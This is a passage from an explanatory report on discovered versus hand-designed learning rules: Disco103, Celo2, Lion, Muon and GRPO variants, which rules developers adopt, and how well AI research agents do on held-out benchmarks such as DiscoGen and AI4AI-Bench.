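A team's score can rise because an agent has improved, because its partner has, or because they have adapted to each other. To tell these apart, Luo and Li swapped trained partners for untrained ones. Let J(F, P) be the team's score when agent F plays with partner P, and let 0 and T mark the agents before and after training. In a navigation task where two agents must each reach a goal, training with Disco103 gave

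J(F_T, P_T) − J(F_0, P_0) = 1.07, but
J(F_T, P_0) − J(F_0, P_0) = −0.12.

The team's score improved by 1.07, but the agent did slightly worse with its original untrained partner after training than before. The partner's own learning and the two agents' adaptation to each other contributed 1.19, more than the whole gain. Hand-designed rules have the same problem. In a simulated flocking task, the team score under MAPPO, a hand-designed rule, rose by 1.21 more than its agents' scores with unfamiliar partners did. The difference for Disco103 was 0.65.

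The loss of 0.12 came after fairly short training. When Luo and Li trained for eight times as long, Disco103 overtook MAPPO on the navigation task, with a team score of 1.83 against 1.74. But the score also rewards agents for getting near their goals, and MAPPO was still the better choice for completing the task. Both agents were on their goals in 95 percent of episodes with MAPPO, compared with 68 percent with Disco103. With unfamiliar partners, the figures were 95 and 46 percent.

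In Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a small kitchen, MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with their training partners, while Disco103's scored 2.81. With ten unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents did better, scoring 9.96 to MAPPO's 2.99. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's agents had learned rigid habits that worked only with their training partners. MAPPO's agents spent 28 percent of the time colliding with unfamiliar partners or blocking their way, compared with 13 percent for Disco103's.

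That explanation is plausible, but the result is less favorable to Disco103 than it looks, because untrained agents scored about 13 with the same ten partners, better than either group of trained agents. Most of the scores came from two partners, which were scripted programs that could cook competently. Disco103's agents averaged 47.24 with these two, which contributes 9.45 of their 9.96 overall average. Untrained agents averaged about 64 with them. Disco103's advantage over MAPPO was therefore mostly that its agents interfered less with competent partners, possibly because they had learned less.

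Luo and Li call five of their findings laws, which is too strong a word. Their "scaling law of physical coupling", for example, is a linear trend across six settings of a single flocking task. It relates the strength of the physical forces between the agents to how much more Disco103 benefits than MAPPO when the partner learns from the same shared experience. MAPPO learned faster than Disco103 in all six settings.

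The two studies share a first author, so they are not independent. Together with *GREMLIN*, they show that Disco103 can train agents for many tasks it was not meant for. None of the three repeats DeepMind's central test, which used full-sized games that were not part of the search.

### Which kinds of search find rules that transfer

A search that doesn't rely on meta-gradients might produce rules that transfer better than Disco103. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways to learn parts of an RL algorithm:

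- **Black-box search** adjusts the weights of a neural network by evolution or by meta-gradients.
- **Distillation** trains a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first.
- **Symbolic distillation** looks for a formula that imitates the first network.
- **Language-model proposals** start from a hand-designed algorithm. The model suggests changes as code, sees how well they work and tries again.

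They used these methods to find part of PPO's loss, several optimizers, and a new version of LPG, the rule that Oh and colleagues published in 2020. They ran most of the searches on either a simulated four-legged robot or four simplified Atari games, and tested the results on those tasks and on new ones, such as other robots and a survival game. These methods did best:

| What the search had to find | On the training tasks | On new tasks |
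|---|---|---|
| Part of PPO's loss | Black-box search and distillation | Language model |
| A simple optimizer | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN, an optimizer with many inputs | Black-box search and same-size distillation | Black-box search and same-size distillation |
| OPEN with a memory | Black-box search | Language model |
| LPG | Not compared | Distillation |

Goldie and colleagues also compare, qualitatively, how much experience each method needs. Black-box search is slow and needs a great deal. Distillation needs no more because it uses artificial inputs. Search with a language model needs little because it usually tests tens of candidates, while an evolutionary search might test thousands.

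The language model's algorithms seem to have transferred so well mainly because they were not very new. Its versions of PPO's loss stayed close to PPO, and its best replacement for OPEN with a memory was nearly identical to Adam, the hand-designed optimizer it had started from. People had already tried PPO and Adam on a huge range of problems, so similar algorithms are likely to work widely. The researchers also tuned the learning rate of the language model's optimizers for each test environment.

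These results are mixed evidence for Clune's thesis. The rules that differed most from human designs worked well in the settings they were trained on but were more likely to do poorly elsewhere, while the rules that transferred best got much of their generality from people. Narrow training may partly explain this trade-off, since training on one robot or four small games puts little pressure on a black-box search to find a general rule. DiscoRL's search used many more environments, and its rules transferred well.

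Some of the rankings could also change if someone repeated the experiments. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the cost, so luck may have affected individual results. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model much weaker than today's. It could not make good use of OPEN's many inputs, and much of the code it wrote for that task produced errors. A current model might use the inputs well and write code that runs.

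Language models need a reasonable algorithm to start from, and Goldie and colleagues found no practical one for LPG, whose predictions have no assigned meaning. The same difficulty would arise with DiscoRL. Goldie and colleagues consider black-box search the most scalable option for rules that differ this much from existing algorithms.

### Learned optimizers on larger models

Researchers have tested learned optimizers, which take the place of Adam or its variant AdamW, on much larger networks than learned RL rules.

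The most ambitious attempt was VeLO, in 2022, which aimed to be a general-purpose optimizer that needed no tuning. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put the compute used in its search at 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times what was used to train GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks, but not on models with more than about 600 million parameters. In their tests on three Atari-style games, agents trained with VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score than agents trained with AdamW.

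Celo2, a learned optimizer, took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train. VeLO took roughly 650,000 times as many chip-hours, ignoring the differences between the chips. Celo2 was trained on only four tasks, in which small networks classified images of digits, clothing and other objects, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

Moudgil and colleagues achieved this partly by asking the search for less. VeLO chose both the direction and the size of each step. In Celo2, a tiny network outputs a change Δ for every parameter, and the algorithm then divides the changes in each block of parameters by their typical size:

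Δ ← Δ / √(mean of Δ²), and then θ ← θ − ηΔ.

If the network outputs 3 and 4 for two parameters, the rescaled changes are about 0.85 and 1.13. Outputs of 0.03 and 0.04 would give the same result. The learned part therefore determines only how the changes compare with one another, while a person chooses the overall step size η. This avoids the problem with a fixed step size in the earlier example of the gentle and steep tasks.

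A second technique had an even larger effect. During meta-training, Moudgil and colleagues randomly rescaled the parameters of the networks being trained, which made four tasks behave like a much more varied set. In tests of a simpler version of Celo2 on a small language model, leaving this out raised the loss from 3.81 to 4.42, while leaving out the division by typical size raised it only to 3.96. Variety had also helped DiscoRL's search, but here rescaling provided it with almost no extra work.

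Moudgil and colleagues then compared Celo2 with a carefully tuned AdamW on far larger tasks:

| Task | Size relative to the training tasks | Celo2 compared with tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying full-sized photographs (ImageNet) | 30,000 times larger | Better |
| Language model with 1.3 billion parameters | 1,000,000 times larger | Better |
| Atari-style games, using PPO | Not given | About equal |

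The photograph task also ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as any run in the search. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss on this task in about half as many steps, even though VeLO's search had included ImageNet. The comparison with AdamW looks fair, since for the smallest language model Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for Celo2 and used earlier work that had tried 13 for AdamW.

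This is probably the best evidence so far that a learned rule can work at a scale far beyond its training. It also weakens Byrnes's objection about long trials, at least for optimizers, because a search on tiny tasks found a rule that works on a model a million times larger.

Celo2 is much weaker evidence that the learned part is better than what people can write. AdamW is no longer the strongest hand-designed optimizer, and Celo2 borrows an important step from a newer one, Muon. In a test on a language model with 124 million parameters, one version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in applying that step to the output of its learned network instead of to a running average of past gradients. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, so the learned network ended with almost no advantage over the simple average.

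The search's low compute requirement still matters for the replacement claim, because 4.5 GPU-hours is negligible next to the training of even a modest language model. Like DeepMind's figures for DiscoRL, this one excludes the experiments that led to the design. But now that Celo2's design exists, anyone with a single GPU can run a new search in an afternoon, so the compute needed is no longer a good reason to keep using hand-designed optimizers. Learned optimizers still have to be clearly better, and Celo2 wasn't clearly better than Muon. It also uses more memory than Adam, and in these tests the borrowed step made training about 1.3 times slower.

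### Step sizes and actions in new settings

The step size transfers worst. Celo2's best learning rate was 0.000464 for a language model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002, about 23 times smaller, for one with 1.3 billion. If Moudgil and colleagues had used the search to fix a single learning rate on 8-by-8 images, it could hardly have suited both models.

Disco103 has the same limitation. Luo tested it on a larger version of Catch. With a learning rate of 0.01, its agents came close to their final level after about 133,000 interactions and ended with a score of 0.974. With a rate of 0.0003, they took about 500,000 interactions but ended at 0.995. A person still has to decide whether speed or final performance matters more and choose the learning rate accordingly.

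Hand-designed rules also need tuning, so this isn't a disadvantage compared with them. AdamW's learning rate, for example, fell by a factor of about 100 between the same two language models. But the need for human tuning is a gap in the case for AI-GAs, which are supposed to work out how to learn by themselves. VeLO, which was meant to work without this tuning, generalized less well than Celo2, which kept it.

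A rule's inputs and outputs also limit where people can use it. Every neural network trained by gradient descent has gradients and parameters, so Moudgil and colleagues could move Celo2 from tiny images to language models without redesigning it. Disco103 is less portable because it needs a list of actions. Luo and Li simulate robots that move through continuous space, but their analysis treats the possible actions as a finite list.

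The developer of the PyTorch port wrote in a forum post, *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, that they made the port to experiment with training language models, but the post includes no results. Of the learned rules in these tests, only the optimizers, VeLO and Celo2, have been used to train a language model.

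## Which learning rules AI developers use

If the replacement claim is correct, developers will switch to discovered learning rules. A company that spends millions of dollars on a training run has a strong incentive to use the best rule available, so its choice is some evidence of which rule works best. This evidence is only observational, because the company may never have tested the alternatives, but it comes from far larger systems than those in most discovery experiments.

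Developers of large language models use two kinds of learning rule: optimizers and reinforcement learning (RL) objectives. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and an optimizer turns the gradients of the model's errors into parameter changes. During post-training, many developers add RL, in which an objective determines which answers should become more probable and an optimizer again changes the parameters.

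### AdamW and Muon

For about a decade, the usual optimizer was Adam or its close variant AdamW. AdamW changes each parameter w separately:

w ← w − η (m / (√v + ε) + λw).

Here m is a running average of the parameter's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and η is the learning rate. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If one parameter's gradient stays at 0.01 and another's stays at 10, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both parameters move at about the same speed.

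Muon, a learning rule that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength, and a few directions tend to be much stronger than the rest. Muon uses repeated matrix multiplication to bring every strength close to 1, so if two directions have strengths of 10 and 1, it takes steps of about equal size in both.

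### PPO, GRPO and their variants

PPO, a baseline in several of the discovery experiments, limits how far an update can change the policy. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better things went than the value function had predicted. PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, PPO stops pushing a good action's probability up once it has risen by 20 percent.

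GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping but drops the value function. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

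DiscoRL, by contrast, performed far worse without its hand-written value function. The difference probably arises because a language model can attempt the same question many times, so each attempt can be compared with the others. A rule discovered on Atari could not have been shaped by such comparisons, and the best rule for language models may look quite different.

Several variants of GRPO change the clipping. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sets the upper and lower limits separately and skips questions on which every answer earns the same reward. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the separate ratio for each token (a word or part of a word) with one ratio for the whole answer:

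s = (new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)^(1/length).

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If an answer has two tokens, and one has become twice as probable and the other half as probable, s is 1, the same as for an unchanged answer. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) explains why using this mean helps with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A small update can change which sub-networks process a token, so the token's ratio may jump and destabilize training. GSPO is also used outside language models, for example in the robot-control model in *OmniVLA-RL* (2026). The Qwen team's later SAPO makes the clipping gradual.

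Moonshot has trained its Kimi models with a different objective. It subtracts a baseline b from each reward and uses squared error to train the model so that a scaled change in the answer's log-probability matches the result. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that this objective is generally biased. At the policy it is meant to find, the remaining error is the average of (b* − b)², where b* is the exact baseline. If b differs from b*, a different policy may have the lowest error. Hand-designed rules in serious use therefore still have known flaws that a search might be able to fix.

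### What developers report using

DeepSeek describes its training in unusual detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most parts of the model, AdamW for the rest, and GRPO to train specialist models, which are then used to train a single general model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon separately to each attention head, a technique it says had also been validated in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) links GSPO to the Qwen3 models and SAPO to Qwen3-VL, which also handles images.

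| Learning rule | Type | Where developers have used it | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Optimizer | Parts of DeepSeek-V4; most earlier language models | People |
| Muon and its variants | Optimizer | DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2 and K3, GLM-5 | People |
| Momentum balanced across rows and columns | Optimizer | Embeddings in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | People |
| GRPO | RL objective | DeepSeek-V4 | People |
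| GSPO | RL objective | Qwen3 | People |
| SAPO | RL objective | Qwen3-VL | People |
| DAPO | RL objective | ByteDance and Tsinghua | People |
| Squared error with a baseline | RL objective | Kimi | People |
| Lion | Optimizer | Google's search advertising | A search, with simplification by people |

People wrote every learning rule that the table lists for a language model. This is mild evidence that the change described in the replacement claim is not already under way. The evidence is only mild because the table mainly covers Chinese developers that publish their models' weights and omits the companies with the strongest models.

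The history of Muon shows that developers do change learning rules. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that Adam dominated for nearly a decade, while hundreds of proposed alternatives were not widely adopted. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) could name only Kimi K2 as a notable exception to this. DeepSeek then used Muon for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, citing faster convergence and greater stability.

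Researchers have begun to use Muon for RL as well. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), replacing AdamW with Muon under GRPO raised late-training success by 0.095 at one learning rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.009 to 0.182) and by 0.110 at a higher one, though the second interval included zero. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) also reports higher training success, but its recipe combines Muon with several other changes. A better hand-designed optimizer can therefore improve the RL stage without a change to the objective.

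DeepSeek's post-training for V4.1-Flash involved "no algorithmic innovation". The company focused instead on automated pipelines that generate tasks and build environments for agents. This work is close to Clune's third pillar, but it still uses a hand-designed learning rule.

### Lion, an optimizer that a search found

Lion is the main example of a discovered learning rule in commercial use. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found it by searching for optimizers written as short computer programs, as described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Each program received a model's weights, their gradients and a learning rate, and could store two extra values per weight. It could combine these values using 45 mathematical functions.

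The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step it drew two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. It then discarded the oldest program, as did the search that Co-Reyes and colleagues ran for RL losses. Each test trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU V2 chips. A run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but automatic checks for duplicates left only 20,000 to 30,000 to test. The whole effort took about 3,000 TPU days. Random search would not have been enough, since the best of more than 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

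Programs often became too specialized for the small tasks. Their search scores kept rising while their results on a task about 500 times larger got worse, and in half of 50 runs this decline began early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, and only those that beat the baseline were then tested on tasks 100 times larger.

The winning program still needed human editing. It contained an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference to quality, and a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program never used. It also updated its memory in a roundabout way. With g for the gradient, v for the stored average and rounded constants, the program computed

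m = 0.1g + 0.9v, and then v ← −0.1g + 1.1m = 0.01g + 0.99v.

Chen and colleagues replaced the two steps with one. The exact constants were 0.899 and 1.109, which would make the final weight on v about 0.997, so rounding shortened the rule's memory of past gradients by a factor of about three. The finished rule, with m now standing for the stored average, is

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g),
w ← w − η(u + λw),
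m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Apart from the shrinkage term λw, every parameter moves by exactly η, and the gradients determine only the direction. A single new gradient can reverse that direction only if it is more than nine times as large as the average, m. For example, if m is 1 and the new gradient is −5, the sum is 0.4 and w still goes down. If the new gradient is −10, the sum is −0.1 and w goes up.

Lion stores one number per parameter instead of AdamW's two, which let Chen and colleagues train one image model on 8 chips instead of 16. Lion also raised the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the compute for pre-training some of them by up to a factor of five. An image generator trained with Lion matched the final quality it reached with AdamW in 2.3 times fewer steps. Google adopted Lion for the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

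The results for language were weaker. Lion trained models 1.5 to 2 times faster on two small text collections. But when Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 7.5 billion parameters on a much larger collection, they saw no difference in how well the models predicted text. The Lion models did slightly better on benchmark tasks, though Chen and colleagues considered text prediction arguably the more reliable measure. A few outside developers still tried Lion. MosaicML used it to train MPT-7B, an open language model released in May 2023, so at least one released model was trained with a discovered rule.

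### Lion in controlled comparisons

New optimizers often look better than they are because researchers tune them more carefully than the baseline. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast, which is about the speedup many papers had claimed for their new optimizers.

To compare optimizers more fairly, Wen and colleagues tested 11 of them on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any clear improvement, and repeated this until no change helped. The best settings differed considerably between optimizers. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so using the same value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. They compared models only at the end of training, because the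 ranking could change as the learning rate fell. They then calculated how much more text AdamW would have needed to reach the same final loss.

Lion was at most 5 percent slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Its lower memory use could still make it the better choice for a developer short of memory, but large models didn't learn more from each token with Lion than with AdamW.

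The fastest optimizers, including Muon, all used matrix multiplication to adjust the gradient. Chen and colleagues' search could hardly have found them, because people had built AdamW's general form into it, and it lacked the functions needed for advanced methods such as Shampoo, an important forerunner of Muon.

Even Muon's advantage was modest. Muon trained the smallest models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but at 1.2 billion parameters it was only 1.1 times as fast and brought no clear improvement on benchmark tasks. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that it would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. DeepSeek and Moonshot nevertheless chose it for much larger models. The extrapolation may be wrong, or the greater stability that DeepSeek reports may matter more than speed. Either way, developers did not need a large, undisputed gain in speed to switch.

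### How much better learning rules have contributed

There may also be little left to gain from improving optimizers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated which changes made language-model training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 2 means the new method reaches the same performance with half the compute.

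They trained small models with and without various improvements, then extrapolated to the scale of 2023. The total gain came to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to divide up the credit on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
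| All other changes in the estimate, including the optimizer | 2.6 | 12% |

Switching from SGD (plain gradient descent with momentum) to AdamW gave only a 1.67-fold gain, which stayed roughly constant as the models grew. Taken alone, that is about 6 percent of the total on a log scale. The real share is probably smaller because the improvements overlapped. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains are multiplied.

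But the figure of 1.67 may understate AdamW's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD and batches of more than 128 examples. Large developers need big batches to keep thousands of chips in use, so a rule that works with them may help far more than its gain in a small experiment suggests.

The total is also very uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Even with the curves fixed at a compute level that the experiments covered, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale were 25 percent smaller or larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, but finds it plausible that a few changes account for much of the progress.

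Better data probably accounts for much of the remaining progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired training recipes with text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data brought a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes, which included new activation functions and other changes as well as the optimizer. However, Patel and Han worked at a small scale, and they point out that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

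Neither study covers RL, which Patel and Han think produced many of the gains of the last two years. Even those gains may be only partly due to the learning rule. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge grants that algorithmic breakthroughs got RL working for language models, but adds that better pre-training data mattered too. It produced models good enough to earn some reward from the start, which made exploration much easier. It is not known how much a better RL objective could add.

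A search on small tasks can misjudge learning rules because their gains may change with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 as they demanded better performance. A search limited to small models would undervalue a learning rule that behaved like this and overvalue a rule like Muon, whose measured advantage shrinks at larger scales. Better rules may also need more compute before they help much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to exploit them.

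### Why developers rarely use discovered rules

The simplest and best-supported explanation for developers' choice of optimizers is that discovered ones have not been clearly better on large models. Lion did worse relative to other optimizers as models grew, and Celo2 only matched Muon. A good test would compare discovered and hand-designed optimizers on models well above 1.2 billion parameters, with equal tuning. If a discovered optimizer won easily and developers still ignored it, something other than quality would have to explain their choice. RL rules like DiscoRL's have not had a comparable test on a large language model, so their absence from the table is weak evidence about how well they would work.

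The computation needed to discover a learning rule matters mainly because it keeps searches small. A large company can afford the 3,000 TPU days used to find Lion. But the tasks for which Chen and colleagues wanted an optimizer could be more than 10,000 times larger than those in the search, so testing every candidate on them would have taken over 30 million TPU days. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that whether a rule transfers depends on how well the small tasks reproduce the conditions of full-scale training. If the expense of computation is the real obstacle, searches on larger tasks should produce rules that work better on large models, and developers should adopt more learned rules as computation gets cheaper.

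Habit and existing software also favour familiar rules. DeepSeek had to design a new way of dividing Muon's work among its chips, but it did so, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon within about a year of Muon's publication. Engineers may be more reluctant to trust a neural network as a learning rule, since they can't read it when an expensive run goes wrong. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes a related trade-off within program search, where unrestricted code is flexible but often invalid or hard to audit, while narrow search spaces yield only variations on known methods. Researchers could test for this reluctance by turning an opaque rule into an equally good formula and seeing whether developers adopt it. Opacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lion was already a three-line formula that saved memory and it still didn't displace AdamW.

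Some companies may use discovered learning rules without saying so. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides only weak evidence of this. It estimates that firm-specific advantages contributed about as much as shared progress to shrinking the model size needed for a given benchmark score, but those advantages include everything a firm does better than others, including its data. Disclosures to regulators or accounts from former employees could settle the question. Outsiders could not infer the use of a secret learning rule from a sudden gain in training efficiency, because many other improvements could produce the same gain.

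Developers may also expect a better return from other work. A learning rule that is 1.1 times as fast cuts the cost of a training run by 9 percent. That saves a lot of money on a large run, but it is small compared with the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han attribute to data. DeepSeek's choice to work on tasks and environments fits this explanation. If it is right, interest in discovered rules should grow once improvements in data become harder to find, even if the rules get no better.

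## What learned rules show about automated AI research

Several developers that don't use discovered learning rules now give research work to language-model agents, which read a codebase, propose a change, run an experiment and use the result to choose the next change. DiscoRL's success is only partial evidence that such agents will find better learning rules, because its meta-gradient search automates a different part of a researcher's job than the agents do.

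### Two kinds of automation

A meta-gradient search adjusts numbers inside a design that people have written. DiscoRL's search set 754,000 of them, but running it longer could not have added a third network to the rule, lengthened the search's 20-update window or replaced the Atari games with better ones. People at DeepMind came up with changes of that kind, wrote the code for them and judged the results.

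A research agent can make such changes, because it can rewrite any file it has access to. It also starts with knowledge of thousands of published methods, while DiscoRL's search started from random weights. But the agent can test only a few ideas. If it has enough compute for only 20 experiments, it depends on having good ideas, whereas a meta-gradient search can improve a rule without anyone having one.

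DiscoRL is some evidence about what AI research agents could achieve. It showed that the best learning rules people had written left room for improvement, at least in video games, so searching for better ones isn't hopeless. Its results depended heavily on the tasks used in the search, and an agent that tests its ideas on a few small problems will also risk overfitting. DiscoRL is almost no evidence about whether an agent can choose promising problems and interpret surprising results, because people did both in that work.

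The two methods could also be combined, with an agent designing the meta-network and the outer loop and a meta-gradient training the weights. At the full scale of Disco103, though, one search takes 122,880 core-hours, so 16 attempts would take almost 2 million. The agent would have to learn most of what it needed from much smaller searches. DeepMind's experiment with grid worlds gives reason for caution about relying on those, because grid worlds produced a much weaker rule than Atari did.

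### Losses and programs written by language models

An early result came in 2024 from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its university collaborators. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues had GPT-4 write losses for training a smaller language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The standard loss for this, DPO, is

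log(1 + e^(−x)), with x = βρ.

Here ρ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one, and β is a constant. GPT-4 first saw some known losses and their scores. It then wrote a new loss as code, a program trained a model with it and returned the model's score on a conversation benchmark, and GPT-4 tried again. After about 100 losses, the researchers singled out one that they called DiscoPOP:

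L = (1 − s) log(1 + e^(−x)) + s e^(−x), with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ)).

DiscoPOP combines two known losses, DPO's loss and the exponential loss from older work on classification. GPT-4 contributed the blend, which uses a weight s that depends on ρ. On the benchmark used in the search, DiscoPOP beat DPO by well under 1 percent. It was also competitive with DPO on held-out tasks, such as summarizing Reddit posts.

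DiscoPOP's blended loss initially pushes the model towards the worse answer. Training starts at ρ = 0, where the loss has a slope of about +0.78 with respect to x when β = 0.05, the value used in the search. DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5, so gradient descent moves the model towards the better answer. Under DiscoPOP, a pair on its own would settle near ρ = −2.4, and pairs go on improving only if what the model learns from other pairs helps them get past about ρ = 1.4. A person would be unlikely to write such a loss on purpose, and nobody has a firm explanation of why it works.

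DiscoPOP was also limited by the conditions under which it was found. Lu and colleagues had kept β fixed during the search, and the loss had trouble converging when they later made β very small or very large.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies a similar loop to whole programs. Gemini models propose edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and a database of good versions supplies starting points for more edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49.

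AlphaEvolve also made a routine used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Gemini models thus helped speed up the training of Gemini models. But the faster routine does the same calculation as the old one, so it doesn't change how a model learns.

DiscoPOP and AlphaEvolve's matrix method were the best of many attempts at problems that people had picked. Researchers need a large set of tasks with proper held-out tests to find out how often agents succeed and whether their algorithms work on new problems.

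### DiscoGen and the problem of held-out tests

In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced DiscoGen, which generates such tasks. They point out that most earlier benchmarks score an agent's algorithm on the datasets the agent used to develop it. DiscoGen instead creates the code for the test datasets only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't tailor its algorithm to them.

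In one example task, the agent must write the loss and the network architecture for an RL system, starting from empty files. It can run experiments on a simulated four-legged robot and on the Atari game Freeway. The finished algorithm must then train RL agents on two new tasks: pushing objects with a robot arm and playing the survival game Craftax. The optimizer and the training loop stay fixed, and the program undoes any edits to them before the test.

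A domain with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code yields

N = 6b (2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

tasks. The 6 covers three possible goals (final score, speed or energy use) and two starting points (empty files or a standard algorithm). The agent has to replace at least one part, which gives 2^m − 1 choices. Each dataset goes to development, to testing or to neither, which gives 3^d arrangements, and the remaining terms remove those with nothing to develop on or nothing to test on. For ordinary RL, with m = 6, d = 13 and b = 3, the total is about 1.8 billion.

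The 14 domains together have 99 billion tasks, but this number overstates their variety. Multi-agent RL accounts for 98 percent of the tasks, and the median domain has about 60,000. Two tasks may also differ by only one dataset. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend sampling evenly across domains.

They tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a fixed selection of tasks that started from empty files. The baseline was the ordinary hand-designed code, which the agents were free to reproduce. To compare algorithms across tasks, Goldie and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

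| Algorithms from | Attempts that ran successfully | Elo on development datasets | Elo on held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (baseline) | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 98 Elo points below the baseline on the development datasets, which corresponds to beating it about 36 percent of the time. On the held-out datasets it scored 146 points below, which lowers the win rate to about 30 percent, so part of what the agent achieved during development did not carry over. Many attempts failed outright because of syntax errors or because the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of the development data.

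Success also fell as the tasks became more open-ended. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 71.3 percent of the time when it wrote one part of the algorithm, but 40.5 percent when it had to write every part at once. In a separate test on quick tasks, giving it a standard algorithm as a starting point raised the rate from 75.4 to 92.4 percent, but the results often stayed close to that algorithm. These models did worst with the freedom that distinguishes research agents from a meta-gradient search. All three were well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

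Goldie and colleagues also added an outer loop, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions 30 times, guided by how well the resulting algorithms did on held-out datasets. One version used the same task all 30 times, and others used 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. On domains that played no part in this process, the agent's rating rose steadily with the number of tasks, from 983 to 1024. The gain is small, equivalent to winning 56 percent of comparisons, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. But it is consistent with DiscoRL's searches, in which more Atari games led to better results on ProcGen. The development datasets showed no such trend, so a benchmark without held-out datasets would not have revealed it.

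### What agents change when they can change anything

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (August 2026) used stronger models. They gave agents ten working research repositories and asked them to improve the training algorithm in each. An agent had four hours on one GPU and could check its progress with a quick proxy measurement. It then submitted only its code. The researchers ran that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent never had access to. As a baseline, they ran the repository's original code under the same conditions.

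To average results as different as a solve rate and an image-quality score, they put every task on one scale, where 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. For a simple measure with a baseline of b and a perfect result of x*, an improved result x scores

0.1 + 0.9 (x − b) / (x* − b).

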